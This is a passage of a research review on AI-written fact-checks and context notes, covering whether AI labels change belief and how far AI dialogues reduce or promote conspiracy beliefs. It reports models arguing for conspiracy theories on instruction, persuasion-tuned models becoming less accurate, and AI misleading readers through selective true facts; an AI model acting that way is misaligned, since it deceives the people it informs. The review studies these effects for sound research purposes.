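These ratings don't show that ordinary readers changed their beliefs. Li and Bakker's raters had volunteered for Community Notes and chose which notes to judge, so people who dismiss anything written by an AI may be missing from the data. Raters reported whether a note was helpful, but not what they thought of the claim before or after reading it.

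A reader may therefore rate a note low and still accept its correction. In the field test, raters called the note incorrect in only about a quarter of their critical ratings of AI notes. A conservative who marks a note on the Pratt post as unnecessary may accept that every update contained votes for him but find the note petty. Lower ratings from the right make AI notes harder to get approved, but they don't show that the notes persuade conservatives any less. Researchers have to ask readers what they believe to find that out.

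## Do short AI fact-checks change beliefs, and does the AI label matter?

Short AI fact-checks can change what readers believe, but when the AI is wrong or unsure, readers can end up further from the truth. Telling readers that an AI wrote the fact-check makes little difference on average. The AI label seems to help with people who distrust the news media, and one experiment suggests it helps a little with Republicans.

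### What ChatGPT's fact-checks did in 2023

In an early test, *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) showed Americans 40 real political headlines, half of them true, with equal numbers favouring each party. Some participants said whether they believed each headline, and others said whether they would share it. In both groups, some people saw only the headlines, some also saw ChatGPT's answer to whether each headline was likely to be true, and some could click to see that answer. The study had 2,159 participants, including a later group that read fact-checks written by people.

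ChatGPT, which then ran on the GPT-3.5 model, identified 18 of the 20 false headlines. Yet its answers did not help readers tell true headlines from false ones. Discernment was 4.5 percentage points lower among people who saw the answers than among people who didn't, with a 95% confidence interval from 10.0 points lower to 0.9 higher. The results for each kind of verdict explain most of this:

| Headlines | ChatGPT's verdict | Number | Change in belief |
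| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True | True | 3 | Not significant |
| True | Unsure | 13 | Not significant |
| True | False | 4 | −12.8 points |
| False | Unsure | 2 | +9.1 points |
| False | False | 18 | Not significant |

The four wrong verdicts lowered average belief in true headlines by about 2.6 points (12.8 × 4/20), and the two hedged verdicts raised average belief in false headlines by about 0.9 points (9.1 × 2/20). Together they account for 3.5 of the 4.5 points. But both effects come from few headlines, and two are too few to show that hedging generally makes people believe false stories.

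Hedging could still plausibly make people more likely to believe a story. In its hedged answers, ChatGPT often described a story as possible but added that it had no information about it. A Pratt supporter who asked about the missing votes and got that reply could reasonably take it as mild support. However, DeVerna and colleagues point out that in earlier research, readers took an uncertain fact-check as a sign that the claim was false.

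ChatGPT's 18 correct verdicts on false headlines had no significant effect on belief. Fact-checks written by people also hardly lowered belief in the false headlines, but they raised belief in the true ones by 15.6 points and improved discernment by 18.1 points. So readers mostly needed reassurance about true stories, and ChatGPT confirmed only 3 of the 20.

The comparison between human and AI fact-checks was unfair. The human fact-checks all opened with a clear and correct verdict, while ChatGPT hedged on 15 of the 40 headlines. The researchers also recruited the participants who saw human fact-checks a year after the others, when some of the true stories may have been better known. They never told these participants who had written the fact-checks, so the experiment can't show whether the AI label mattered.

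Similarly, ChatGPT's answers did not change sharing discernment, because two effects roughly cancelled out. People became 11.1 points more willing to share true headlines that ChatGPT had confirmed, and 9.8 points more willing to share false headlines for which it gave an uncertain answer.

Among people who could choose whether to see ChatGPT's answer, belief in the headlines it had correctly identified as false was 29 points higher when they clicked to see the answer than when they didn't. They may have clicked on headlines they already believed, hoping for confirmation, and then ignored the reply, so the answers probably didn't cause the difference. The same problem would affect any study of people who ask Grok about posts on X, since they choose which posts to ask about.

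### How accurate are AI fact-checkers now?

According to *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a reanalysis of the data, ChatGPT judged 52% of the headlines correctly if "unsure" counts as wrong, about the same as chance. One likely reason is that the true headlines were more recent than the false ones, so the model had seen less about them in training, and it couldn't search the web. The harms in the 2023 experiment are therefore a poor guide to what a more accurate AI would do.

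In the most thorough test since then, *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025), researchers gave 15 models more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had checked and had them predict its rating on a six-point scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire". They scored the models with macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives the six ratings equal weight, so a model can't do well by getting only the common ratings right.

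Models working from memory scored between about 0.1 and 0.3. Versions trained to reason at length before answering scored only 0.06 higher on average. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50, to about 0.77, but it didn't help Google's models, which rarely cited what they found. Given summaries of PolitiFact articles, GPT-4o scored 0.90.

DeVerna and colleagues conclude that models mainly lack the right information, not the ability to reason about it. They may be right, but this test is weak evidence for it, because a model could score well by copying PolitiFact's verdict. Each summary ended with the verdict, and the summary for the claim in question was among the top three results 96% of the time. Search gave GPT-4o a similar advantage, since 46% of its answers linked to the PolitiFact article about the claim. The high scores show that models can find and use a professional's answer, but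 not how well they would do on a new rumour, like the one about Pratt's votes, before any professional had looked at it.

The low scores probably understate how well AI can check facts. The six-point scale penalises a model for choosing "False" when PolitiFact chose "Pants on Fire", a distinction that a note writer doesn't need. In an earlier study that the researchers cite, GPT-3 got nearly 70% of PolitiFact claims right when it only had to choose between true and false. The models in the 2025 test, such as GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 2.0, are also well behind today's.

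Tests from 2026 are smaller but cover more recent chatbots. NPR and NewsGuard asked popular chatbots about false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Huo (2026) reports in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* that the chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to repeat them uncritically. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse.

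Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, published a less encouraging result two days earlier. Several models gave its staff misinformation about false claims then circulating online, on subjects including wars, AI-generated images and royal feuds. Some did so even after the charity published its own fact-checks.

The charity's staff also asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that the answers were mostly accurate, and that no chatbot repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive civic questions, on subjects such as voter ID and asylum support. When chatbots made mistakes, they gave outdated figures as current or described rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. Some also changed their answers from one day to the next.

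Current models seem reliable on well-documented falsehoods and less reliable on new claims, images and recently changed rules. Inconsistency matters more for a context note than for a chatbot, because someone who gets a bad answer from a chatbot might ask again later, while a platform shows the same note to everyone. On X, human raters can stop a bad draft, although they called AI notes incorrect about as often as human ones.

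### Does the label change what readers believe?

Horne (2024), in *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?*, tested the effect of changing only a warning's named source. In May 2023, 2,049 American users of Facebook and Twitter each saw eight posts, four of them false. Depending on the participant's group, the false posts carried either no warning or one attributed to the platform, other users, fact-checkers or an AI tool. Participants rated how much they trusted each post and how likely they were to share it.

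All four warnings lowered trust in the false posts. The AI's warning lowered it most, by a modest margin, followed by those from fact-checkers, other users and the platform. The difference came from people with little trust in news organisations, who responded significantly more to the AI's warning than to any of the others. Among people who trusted news organisations, the AI's warning worked no better than the others.

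Horne found no reliable differences by political leaning, but only 418 participants were conservative or very conservative, about 84 in each of the five groups. A sample that small could easily miss a moderate difference between parties.

Warnings are very short, but a context note has to persuade people with an explanation. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) tested longer messages in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*. They gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about one of four policies, such as whether colleges may pay student athletes, after correcting its factual errors by hand. One group was told that an expert AI model wrote the message, another that a human policy expert did, and the rest were told nothing about the author. Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

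The messages moved support by 9.7 points on average. Messages with the AI label were 0.1 points more persuasive than those with no label (95% confidence interval from 1.7 points less to 2.0 more) and 1.0 point less persuasive than those with the human label (from 2.9 less to 0.8 more). The AI label could therefore have reduced the message's effect by up to about a fifth compared with no label, but the best estimate is no reduction. The labels didn't significantly change how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it, and party made no difference. Older people may be an exception, since they responded less to messages with the AI label than to those with the human one.

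Most participants believed the labels, so the null result isn't because people ignored them. But Gallegos and colleagues deliberately chose policies that don't divide the parties much, described both the AI and the person as experts, and didn't tell participants they were wrong about anything. People may be less accepting of an AI that corrects a claim by a politician they support.

Other studies have found that AI labels lower belief, but they labeled the original content rather than a correction. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, found that the label "Generated by Artificial Intelligence" lowered headlines' combined ratings for accuracy and sharing by 2.7 percentage points, while the label "False" lowered them by 9.3. The AI label lowered ratings for both true and false headlines, even when people had written them. *AI labeling reduces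 the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), which used a representative sample of British adults, found a similar fall in an article's perceived accuracy, with few wider effects.

Images show the same pattern. In Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues' *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2026), a survey of 1,354 people, labels on AI-generated images made people less likely to believe accompanying false claims. The labels also made people doubt true claims shown with labelled images and more likely to believe false claims shown with human-made images.

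These readers seem to have treated "AI-generated" as a weak sign that something was untrue. If they treated notes the same way, an AI label would make a correction less convincing. The effect should be smaller for notes, because they link to a source. Altay and Gilardi cite a study in which people trusted news articles less when they were labeled AI-generated, but much of that effect disappeared when the articles listed the sources the AI had used.

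### Does the label change what people do?

Hegemann, in *The effects of different fact-checking interventions on engagement with political misinformation*, measured only engagement. In September 2025 she recruited 1,450 Republicans to scroll through a mock-up of Facebook, where they could like, share or comment on posts. Each person saw 17 posts that endorsed real statements by Donald Trump, 12 of them misleading. The software randomly gave each post either no label or a label from fact-checkers, other users or an AI. Hegemann had predicted in her preregistration that the AI label would work worst.

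| Label on misleading posts | Posts engaged with | Change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 57.5% | |
| Fact-checkers | 56.5% | −1.0 (not significant) |
| Other users | 55.4% | −2.1 |
| AI | 55.2% | −2.3 |

The AI label worked best, by 1.3 points over the fact-checkers' label. The labels also improved discernment, widening the gap in engagement between true and misleading posts by 2.9 points.

In her article about the experiment, *AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans' engagement* (2025), Hegemann emphasises that the AI's advantage over professional fact-checkers survived her robustness checks, while other users' advantage did not. This makes the AI sound more distinctive than it was. In those checks, the AI beat fact-checkers by 1.2 to 1.3 points, other users beat them by 0.9 to 1.1, and the AI never beat other users by more than 0.2. It would be fairer to say that Republicans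 responded slightly better to an AI or to other users than to professional fact-checkers.

All the effects were small. If 1,000 Republicans saw a misleading post, about 575 would engage with it if it had no label, 565 if it had a fact-checkers' label and 552 if it had an AI label. Trump was the source of every statement, and corrections of very famous politicians usually do little, so the labels might work better on ordinary posts. Engagement included comments, so a comment saying the post was wrong counted the same as one supporting it.

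Hegemann didn't recruit Democrats, so her study can't show whether the AI label works differently across parties. Her results do suggest that attitudes toward AI may have changed since a 2020 experiment she cites by Yaqub and colleagues. In that experiment, an AI label made Republicans more willing to share false stories, while fact-checkers' labels worked best. Chatbots were unfamiliar to most people then, though differences in design could also explain the contrast.

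In Horne's experiment, labels from the AI and from fact-checkers reduced willingness to share false posts the most, and labels from other users had no significant effect. That conflicts with Hegemann's finding that users did about as well as the AI. Horne collected his data in 2023, when many Americans might not yet have seen Community Notes, and most of his participants were liberal or moderate. The correlation between trust in a post and willingness to share it was only 0.3.

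### What people say they prefer

Results differ in surveys where people judge which labels work best. Jia and Lee (2024), in *Journalistic interventions matter*, showed 1,003 Americans an example label and asked how effective it would be from each of four sources, and how confident they were in it. On a scale from 1 to 7, fact-checkers scored 4.24, news media 4.12, algorithms 4.02 and other users 3.88. Republicans gave all four lower scores than Democrats did.

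Fact-checkers scored 0.22 points higher than algorithms, a statistically significant but small difference of about a sixth of a standard deviation. Party explained about six times as much of the variation in scores as the label's source did. This suggests that people who dislike fact-check labels dislike them regardless of who issues them.

Jia and Lee conclude that platforms shouldn't rely too much on algorithms and crowds. But their survey measured opinions about labels, and Horne found that an AI label lowered trust in false posts at least as much as a fact-checker's label did. People may be bad at predicting what will influence them. Respectable institutions are the natural answer when people are asked which labels should work, but someone scrolling through posts may not consider who issued the warning.

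The survey is also old. Jia and Lee ran it in March 2022, months before the release of ChatGPT, and asked about "algorithms", which might have made people think of the software that chooses what appears in their feed. People now have much more experience with AI that writes explanations, and might rank it higher or lower in a new survey.

### The machine heuristic

Many researchers in this field expect AI labels to help because of the *machine heuristic*, a mental shortcut in which people who learn that a machine did a job assume, without looking at the work, that the result is objective and accurate. In the case of the Pratt rumour, a supporter might think that a journalist wants Pratt to lose but that a computer doesn't care who is mayor.

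Lan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Agency in Fact-Checking*, describe a negative version, the assumption that machines are too mechanical for tasks that need human judgement. Someone who holds both views could trust an AI to count votes but not to decide whether a politician's remark was misleading.

In *When an AI Says It Is False*, Liao, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 291 Americans social media posts that either an AI or human fact-checkers had supposedly flagged as false. The flag came with evidence that contradicted the post, a remark about suspicious wording, or no explanation. They measured trust in the fact-checker, not belief in the posts.

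People trusted AI and human fact-checkers about equally. According to Penn State's *Users trust AI and human fact-checkers equally, but for different reasons*, participants saw AI as objective and accurate but lacking in human judgement, and the two views cancelled out. With fewer than 50 people for each combination of source and explanation, the study could have missed a moderate difference in trust.

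Participants preferred some explanation to none, and they understood explanations based on evidence better than remarks about wording. But evidence was also more likely to make them think that a machine lacks the judgement for the job. They thought AI was good at spotting telltale signs in a text, and humans were better at weighing evidence from several sources. Writing a context note requires weighing sources, so an AI that writes notes is doing work that participants thought humans do better. Experience with the notes may change their minds, since raters on X credit AI notes with good sources more often than they do human notes.

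*Can professional or AI fact-checking protect trust in journalism from political attacks?* (2026) reports an experiment in which 526 people saw a political influencer's attack on a news outlet and then a fact-check of it. Attributing the fact-check to an AI made it no more effective than attributing it to a human, even among people who believed strongly that machines are objective. If the positive shortcut were powerful, the AI label should have helped most with these people.

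There is better evidence for a narrower claim, that an AI label helps with people who distrust the human alternatives. Horne's result for people who distrust the news media and Hegemann's for Republicans both fit this claim. Lan and colleagues found something similar in an experiment with 506 people who read news about a conspiracy theory. Conspiracy-minded readers who saw an AI fact-checker as objective were more inclined to act against the story, for example by warning others about it. But the study measured only intentions, and it couldn't show that seeing the AI as objective caused those intentions.

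These people may just be relieved that the label isn't from a fact-checker, and have no special faith in machines. Hegemann's experiment fits this explanation, because other users did about as well as the AI. Horne's distrustful participants, however, responded better to the AI than to other users, which suggests that the AI has an appeal of its own. An experiment with more conservatives that also asked participants to rate each source's bias could settle this.

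### Competence, neutrality and effort

Readers who learn that an AI wrote a note might see the writer as competent or impartial, or think that nobody put much effort into the note. Most experiments label the note simply as "AI", which may suggest all three at once. An average effect near zero could therefore mean either that the label doesn't matter or that good and bad impressions cancel out.

Competence is the easiest to vary, because researchers can tell people how accurate the system is. In Amaddio, Goebel and colleagues' *Prior beliefs & automated fact checking* (2026), people's existing beliefs shaped how they reacted to an automated fact-checker, but less so when they learned that it was 97% accurate. A platform could publish an accuracy figure for its own AI writer, but it would need an independent measure of accuracy rather than the share of notes that raters approve.

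An AI's appearance of neutrality is more fragile. The GPT models that DeVerna and colleagues tested with web search tended to cite credible websites that lean left, even when the researchers excluded PolitiFact. A site counted as leaning left if Democrats on Twitter shared links to it more than Republicans did, which describes its audience, not the accuracy or slant of its articles. NewsGuard rated nearly 99% of the cited sources as generally credible, according to *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, from Stanford's Tech Impact and Policy Center. But a conservative who clicks through to CNN may not care about NewsGuard's ratings, and may stop thinking of the AI as neutral.

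The impression may also depend on which AI is named. Horne and Hegemann attributed their labels to AI in general, and readers may feel differently about Grok, whose owner's politics are well known. Gallegos and colleagues raise the same possibility about their own result.

Explaining how a fact-checker works may make it look more neutral than labeling it "AI" does. In the experiment with the political influencer, telling people about the fact-checking process narrowed the partisan gap in how credible they found the fact-checker.

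People seem to doubt headlines with an unexplained AI label because they assume that no human was involved. In a second experiment, Altay and Gilardi told some participants what the label meant. The label did not reduce belief when it meant that AI had polished the text or written a first draft. But when it meant that AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article, it reduced belief about as much as a label with no explanation.

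That assumption would be wrong for notes on X, because human raters have to approve them. Raters see X's AI mark, but people who only read the note under a post may not. If raters react as Altay and Gilardi's participants did, a fuller description on the detail page, such as "Drafted by AI, approved by people who often disagree", might reduce trust less than "AI" alone. This description couldn't go on the rating form, because nobody has approved the note at that stage.

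## How far can an AI move a false belief by arguing with the person who holds it?

A few minutes of argument with an AI lowers people's confidence in a conspiracy theory by roughly 7 to 17 points out of 100, and in the first experiment of this kind the drop was still there two months later. Most people still believe the theory afterwards, but less firmly. An AI that argues *for* a conspiracy theory can move people about as far, so an AI's success at persuading people isn't evidence that it is right. A context note can't respond to its reader's arguments, so it probably has only part of this effect.

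### The original experiment

Fact-checkers usually write one correction for everybody, but people believe the same theory for different reasons. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected that corrections fail when they don't address the evidence that convinced a particular person. A language model can respond to whatever evidence the person brings up. To test this, they recruited Americans online and took them through five steps:

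1. Each person described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it.
2. The model, GPT-4 Turbo, condensed this into a short statement, and the person rated their confidence in it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers dropped people who rated it below 50.
3. The researchers randomly assigned 60% of the rest to a conversation in which the model tried to talk them out of the theory. The other 40%, the control group, talked to the model about a neutral subject.
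4. After three rounds of messages, which took 8.4 minutes on average, everyone rated the same statement again.
5. The researchers asked for the rating again ten days and two months later.

Confidence fell by 21.4% among people who argued with the AI and by 1.0% in the control group. On the 0-to-100 confidence scale, the difference between the groups was 16.8 points (95% confidence interval 13.8 to 19.7). Someone who started at 80 would typically end at about 63. Of those who argued with the AI, 27.4% rated their theory below 50 afterward, so nearly three-quarters still didn't think it was probably false.

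Corrections often fade within weeks, but participants' average confidence in the false belief was almost exactly the same two months later as it was right after the conversation. About 14% of participants didn't come back for the follow-up, but even if all of them had returned to their original belief, the effect would still have been 12.7 points.

A second study with slightly different questions found an effect of 12.3 points. The method also worked on theories tied to party politics, such as fraud in the 2020 election (10.6 points). It worked less well on people who said the theory was extremely important to their worldview (5.8 points, interval 0.3 to 11.4). People who trusted AI and institutions changed their beliefs more than others did, while political orientation made no consistent difference.

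*Science*, which published the paper, has since issued an expression of concern about it. According to Phelan's summary, *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, some published values were hard to reproduce from the public data, and the researchers had applied their rules for screening participants inconsistently. They told Retraction Watch, for *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, that the findings still stood after a reanalysis. Their corrected archive, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, published in September 2026, reduces the main sample from 2,190 to 2,044 people and still reports a fall in belief of about 20% that lasted two months. The correction may have changed exact figures such as the 16.8 points, but the later experiments are a better reason for confidence in the general result.

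### Later tests, including on breaking news

Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, tested the method on 1,802 Republicans who believed that fraud had affected the 2020 election. Arguing with the AI lowered their confidence in that belief more than a control conversation or a simple statement that the theory was wrong. The firmest believers changed their minds most. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, extended the result to much older theories.

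In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) studied British and American people with negative views of the COVID-19 vaccine, a harder audience to persuade. Their confidence in COVID conspiracy theories fell by 7.9 points relative to a control group, about half the effect in the first 2024 study. Beliefs about one's own health are probably harder to give up than beliefs about the Kennedy assassination, the most common topic in 2024.

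Context notes usually deal with newer rumours, like the one about Pratt's missing votes, for which there may be little evidence either way. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, ran two experiments, one within days of the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024 and the other within days of the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Participants who suspected a conspiracy argued with an AI about it, read a list of 15 sourced facts about the event, or discussed with an AI whether cats or dogs make better companions.

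| Fall in confidence, compared with the pet discussion | Trump (472 people) | Kirk (1,042 people) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Argued with the AI | 7.0 | 7.5 |
| Read the list of facts | 1.4 | 1.0 |

The treatment effect did not differ reliably between Republicans and Democrats. The list did better on a direct question about whether there had been a cover-up. After the Trump shooting, it lowered belief on that question by about 3.8 points, a little over half the conversation's effect.

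The conversations had drawbacks that the list didn't. In the Trump experiment, 32 people quit partway through the argument with the AI, compared with 3 who quit the pet discussion and none who quit the list. The researchers counted the beliefs of those who quit as unchanged, which is reasonable, but on a platform nobody would be paying people to stay. In the Kirk experiment, the AI wrongly told 34 participants that Kirk had not been murdered, probably because the shooting was missing from its training data.

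Costello, Rabb and colleagues also tested whether people who had argued with the AI were less suspicious of the next event. After a second attempt on Trump's life two months later, their odds of saying that only a select few would ever know the truth were about half those of other participants. But people who had discussed Kirk's death with the AI were just as suspicious as others about a later attack on a church in Michigan. They were slightly less inclined to believe other popular conspiracy theories, but this difference was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for who had returned to the survey. One good correction may therefore not protect readers from the next rumour.

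### Which part of the conversation does the work?

A debunking dialogue combines facts, a friendly tone, attention to the person's own reasons and the experience of talking to a machine. To separate the effects of these elements, *Just the facts* tested eight versions of the dialogue on 1,297 people, and the effect persisted despite most of the changes. Costello, Rabb and colleagues reviewed experiments of this type and identified relevant facts and evidence as the key ingredient.

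Tone seems to matter less. In Ballot and colleagues' experiment, the AI's replies still worked after a second model rewrote them to sound more like a person, which made them less polite and more confrontational.

Answering a person's actual claim seems to matter more than adapting the message to the kind of person they are. Hopkins and colleagues compared a version of the AI that tailored its arguments to the information behind the person's theory with one that appealed to the person's values, and found no significant difference. Both versions answered the participant's specific claim, whereas the list of facts about the Trump and Kirk shootings didn't, and the list hardly changed people's confidence in their own theories. This conclusion is uncertain because the conversation also took more time and effort than the list, and either might explain some of the difference.

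*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of the question, looked at political opinions instead of conspiracy theories. In it, 19 language models argued with 76,977 people about 707 political issues. Extra training for persuasion made a model up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions up to 27%. With a 51% gain, a model that had moved opinion by 8 points would move it by about 12. Personalising the messages and using bigger models made less difference. The most effective methods worked by getting the models to give people more information.

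Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 of the models' claims and found that the methods that made the models more persuasive also systematically made them less accurate. A model that has to produce many persuasive factual claims may run out of true ones. Training an AI note writer on how far its notes change readers' minds could therefore reward convincing errors.

Facts can't be the whole explanation, though, because the dialogues also worked when there were few facts to give. In the days after the Trump shooting, investigators had published almost nothing about the gunman's motives. The AI spent less of its time on evidence and reasoning than it did in conversations about older conspiracy theories. It more often pointed out how much was still unknown, asked people what would change their minds, and told them to rely on credible sources. Costello, Rabb and colleagues suggest that new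 beliefs are easier to shift because people don't yet hold them firmly and have little evidence for them. They didn't vary the AI's strategies at random, so their data can't show which one worked.

### Does it matter if people think they are arguing with a person?

In a preregistered experiment with 955 people, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025, *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*) found that dialogues with an AI reduced conspiracy beliefs about equally well whether participants thought they were talking to an AI or a person. This suggests that the effect doesn't depend on people knowing they are talking to a machine.

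Ballot and colleagues found that an AI persuaded vaccine sceptics more when they thought it was a person. They had expected the AI label to work better, because sceptics might feel less judged by a machine. Both debating groups talked to the same model, but one group thought their partner was training as a journalist or social worker or studying communication. Compared with the control group, confidence fell by 13.8 points in that group and by 7.9 points among people who knew they were talking to an AI, a difference of 5.9 points (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 9.2).

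The most important difference in design may be that Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human. The published statistics imply that this removed about a third of the human-label group, leaving about 180 people. People who doubt a false label may be warier in general, and the AI-label group still contained people like them. The excluded participants had held their theories about as firmly as the others, but that doesn't show that they were as easy to persuade.

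By a rough calculation, if the excluded people had changed their minds as much as the AI-label group did, including them would cut the human label's lead from 5.9 points to about 4.0. If they hadn't changed their minds at all, the lead would be about 1.4 points. It would disappear only if they had become more convinced of their theories. So the human label probably did help in this experiment, but it is hard to say by how much.

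Three other differences could explain why Boissin and colleagues saw no gap:

- **Topic.** Ballot and colleagues' participants discussed COVID, and people are warier of AI on medical matters. Boissin and colleagues let people discuss any conspiracy theory.
- **The human character.** Costello, Rabb and colleagues describe the supposed human in earlier work as an expert. People who distrust the COVID vaccine may be more comfortable with a trainee than with an expert, though neither study tested this.
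- **Timing.** Ballot and colleagues collected their data later, and suspect that people have grown more cautious about chatbots through bad experiences and news coverage.

Participants in the health experiment also rated the AI as less neutral than the supposed human, which conflicts with the idea that people see machines as objective. In a statistical model, perceived neutrality accounted for about 3.9 of the 5.9 points. But participants rated neutrality after the conversation, so those who had already changed their minds may have rated their partner as more neutral because of it. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) provide stronger evidence that doubts about neutrality can weaken an AI's influence. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, they found that warning people beforehand that ChatGPT was biased against their party cut persuasion by 28%.

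In both label experiments, people changed their minds whichever label they saw, so the AI label isn't the reason the dialogues work. Honestly labeling the AI may make it somewhat less persuasive on sensitive subjects, but participants who knew they were arguing with an AI still moved by 7.9 points.

### The same method can spread falsehoods

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans across four experiments to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers then randomly assigned an AI to argue for or against the theory. Because participants started out undecided, their belief could move in either direction. Another AI fact-checked the theories and rated 91% of them false. The table shows the change in belief, in points out of 100.

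| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| GPT-4o as sold | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

In the first two rows, the effects in the two directions were statistically indistinguishable. OpenAI's normal safeguards on GPT-4o made almost no difference, since the model followed the instruction to promote the theory 97% of the time. Unlike the other newer models, GPT-5.2 usually argued against a theory when the researchers told it to argue for it, and belief fell by 14.0 points.

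Participants had no good way of telling which AI was misleading them. They rated the two as about equally unbiased, but gave the one promoting conspiracy theories slightly higher marks for the strength of its arguments (4.11 out of 5, against 3.84), and their trust in AI rose more after talking to that one. So changing readers' minds, or being rated strong and fair by them, isn't evidence that an annotator is right. Someone has to check its claims against outside sources.

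Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments cut its power to promote conspiracy theories by about two-thirds, but hardly reduced its power to debunk them. Part of the drop came from the 15% of conversations in which the model no longer argued for the theory, and often ended up arguing against it. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that pushing a model to be as persuasive as possible makes it less accurate, but a model that is correcting a false claim seems to lose little persuasive power by sticking to the truth.

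Accurate statements can still mislead. Even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, the AI raised belief by about 11 points when it had no instruction to be truthful, and by about 5 when it did. It chose suggestive facts and left out context. A note could mislead a reader of the Pratt post in the same way, for example by saying only that vote totals often change after election night. A rater would find nothing wrong with that sentence, so checking a note also means asking what it leaves out.

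When a second conversation corrected the AI's false claims, belief in the theory fell to 5.8 points below where it had started. Large changes of mind were also more common toward the truth. With the first model, 16% of people moved by at least 40 points when the AI argued against a theory, compared with 7% when it argued in favour.

In the fourth experiment, participants also wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. After the AI argued against the theory, the share who would publish a post supporting it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would publish one opposing it rose by 22.2. When the AI argued for the theory, what people would post changed much less, perhaps because they worry that sharing something false would hurt their reputation. Participants didn't publish their posts, so these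 results only show what they intended to do.

The participants started out undecided, so the experiments don't show that an AI could talk firm sceptics into a conspiracy theory. But persuasive ability is no longer rare. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI was more persuasive than ordinary people, the winners of a persuasion tournament, and elite debaters, four of whom were world champions.

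### What carries over to a note

Someone who reads a note in passing sees a few lines instead of several minutes of argument. Researchers could test directly how much this matters by giving people the same correction either as text or as a conversation.

Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, came close to testing this in the last two weeks before the 2024 presidential election. They used "prebunking", or refuting a rumour before people meet it. GPT-4o wrote articles refuting rumours about non-citizens voting or dead people on the voter rolls. Some of the 5,432 registered voters read an article, and others discussed the same material with a chatbot that followed a script. A control group read or discussed unrelated material. Everyone then read two real articles that spread the rumours, and rated their agreement with the false claims from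 0 to 10.

The AI material lowered agreement with the election rumours it discussed by 0.32 points, or about 3 points on a scale of 100. The effect was almost identical for Democrats (0.29), independents (0.30) and Republicans (0.31), although Republicans believed the rumours far more to begin with. It was still 0.20 points when the researchers asked again after the election. The material also lowered belief by 0.48 points in election rumours it hadn't discussed.

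These effects are much smaller than those in the debunking dialogues. Linegar and colleagues included everyone, not just believers, and limited the chatbot to factual material about elections. Also, 31% of the participants assigned to the chatbot sent fewer than three messages.

They report that the article reduced belief in the rumours about as much as the chatbot did. This would be good news for notes, but the comparison is weak because they assigned only 624 people to the article, about a tenth of participants, and 4,808 to the chatbot. Judging by the precision of the overall result, the difference between the two formats has a margin of error of roughly ±0.3 points, about as large as the effect itself. The article could have had almost no effect, or twice the chatbot's effect, and the study would not have detected the difference.

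In the experiments on shootings, a list of facts did far worse than a conversation, but that doesn't settle the matter either. The list described the event in general and didn't rebut anyone's theory, while Linegar and colleagues' article was about the rumour that people were going to read. A note is more like the article, since it addresses the claim in the post. In Drolsbach and colleagues' survey, real notes shifted people's judgements of misleading posts by about as much as some of the dialogues did. But the researchers chose the posts, and many participants probably had no strong opinion to give up.

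Notes are therefore likely to work best on people who have just come across a rumour, and much less well on those who already believe it for reasons the note doesn't mention. The effect that lasted two months was in people who had spent several minutes defending their view, and none of these experiments tested whether the effect of reading a few lines of text can last as long.

A note can reduce false belief more in total than a dialogue, even if it changes each person's belief less, because it can reach more people. Suppose 100,000 people read a note that lowers belief by 2 points on average, and 500 of them accept an invitation to a dialogue that lowers it by 12. The note would lower belief by 200,000 points in total, and the dialogues by 6,000. Dialogues would compare better if the 500 were the rumour's most committed believers, but they may be the least willing to talk. In Linegar and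 colleagues' study, 71% of Republicans sent at least three messages when the chatbot discussed neutral topics, compared with 64% when it tried to refute election rumours.

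## What happens when readers think the AI favours the other party?

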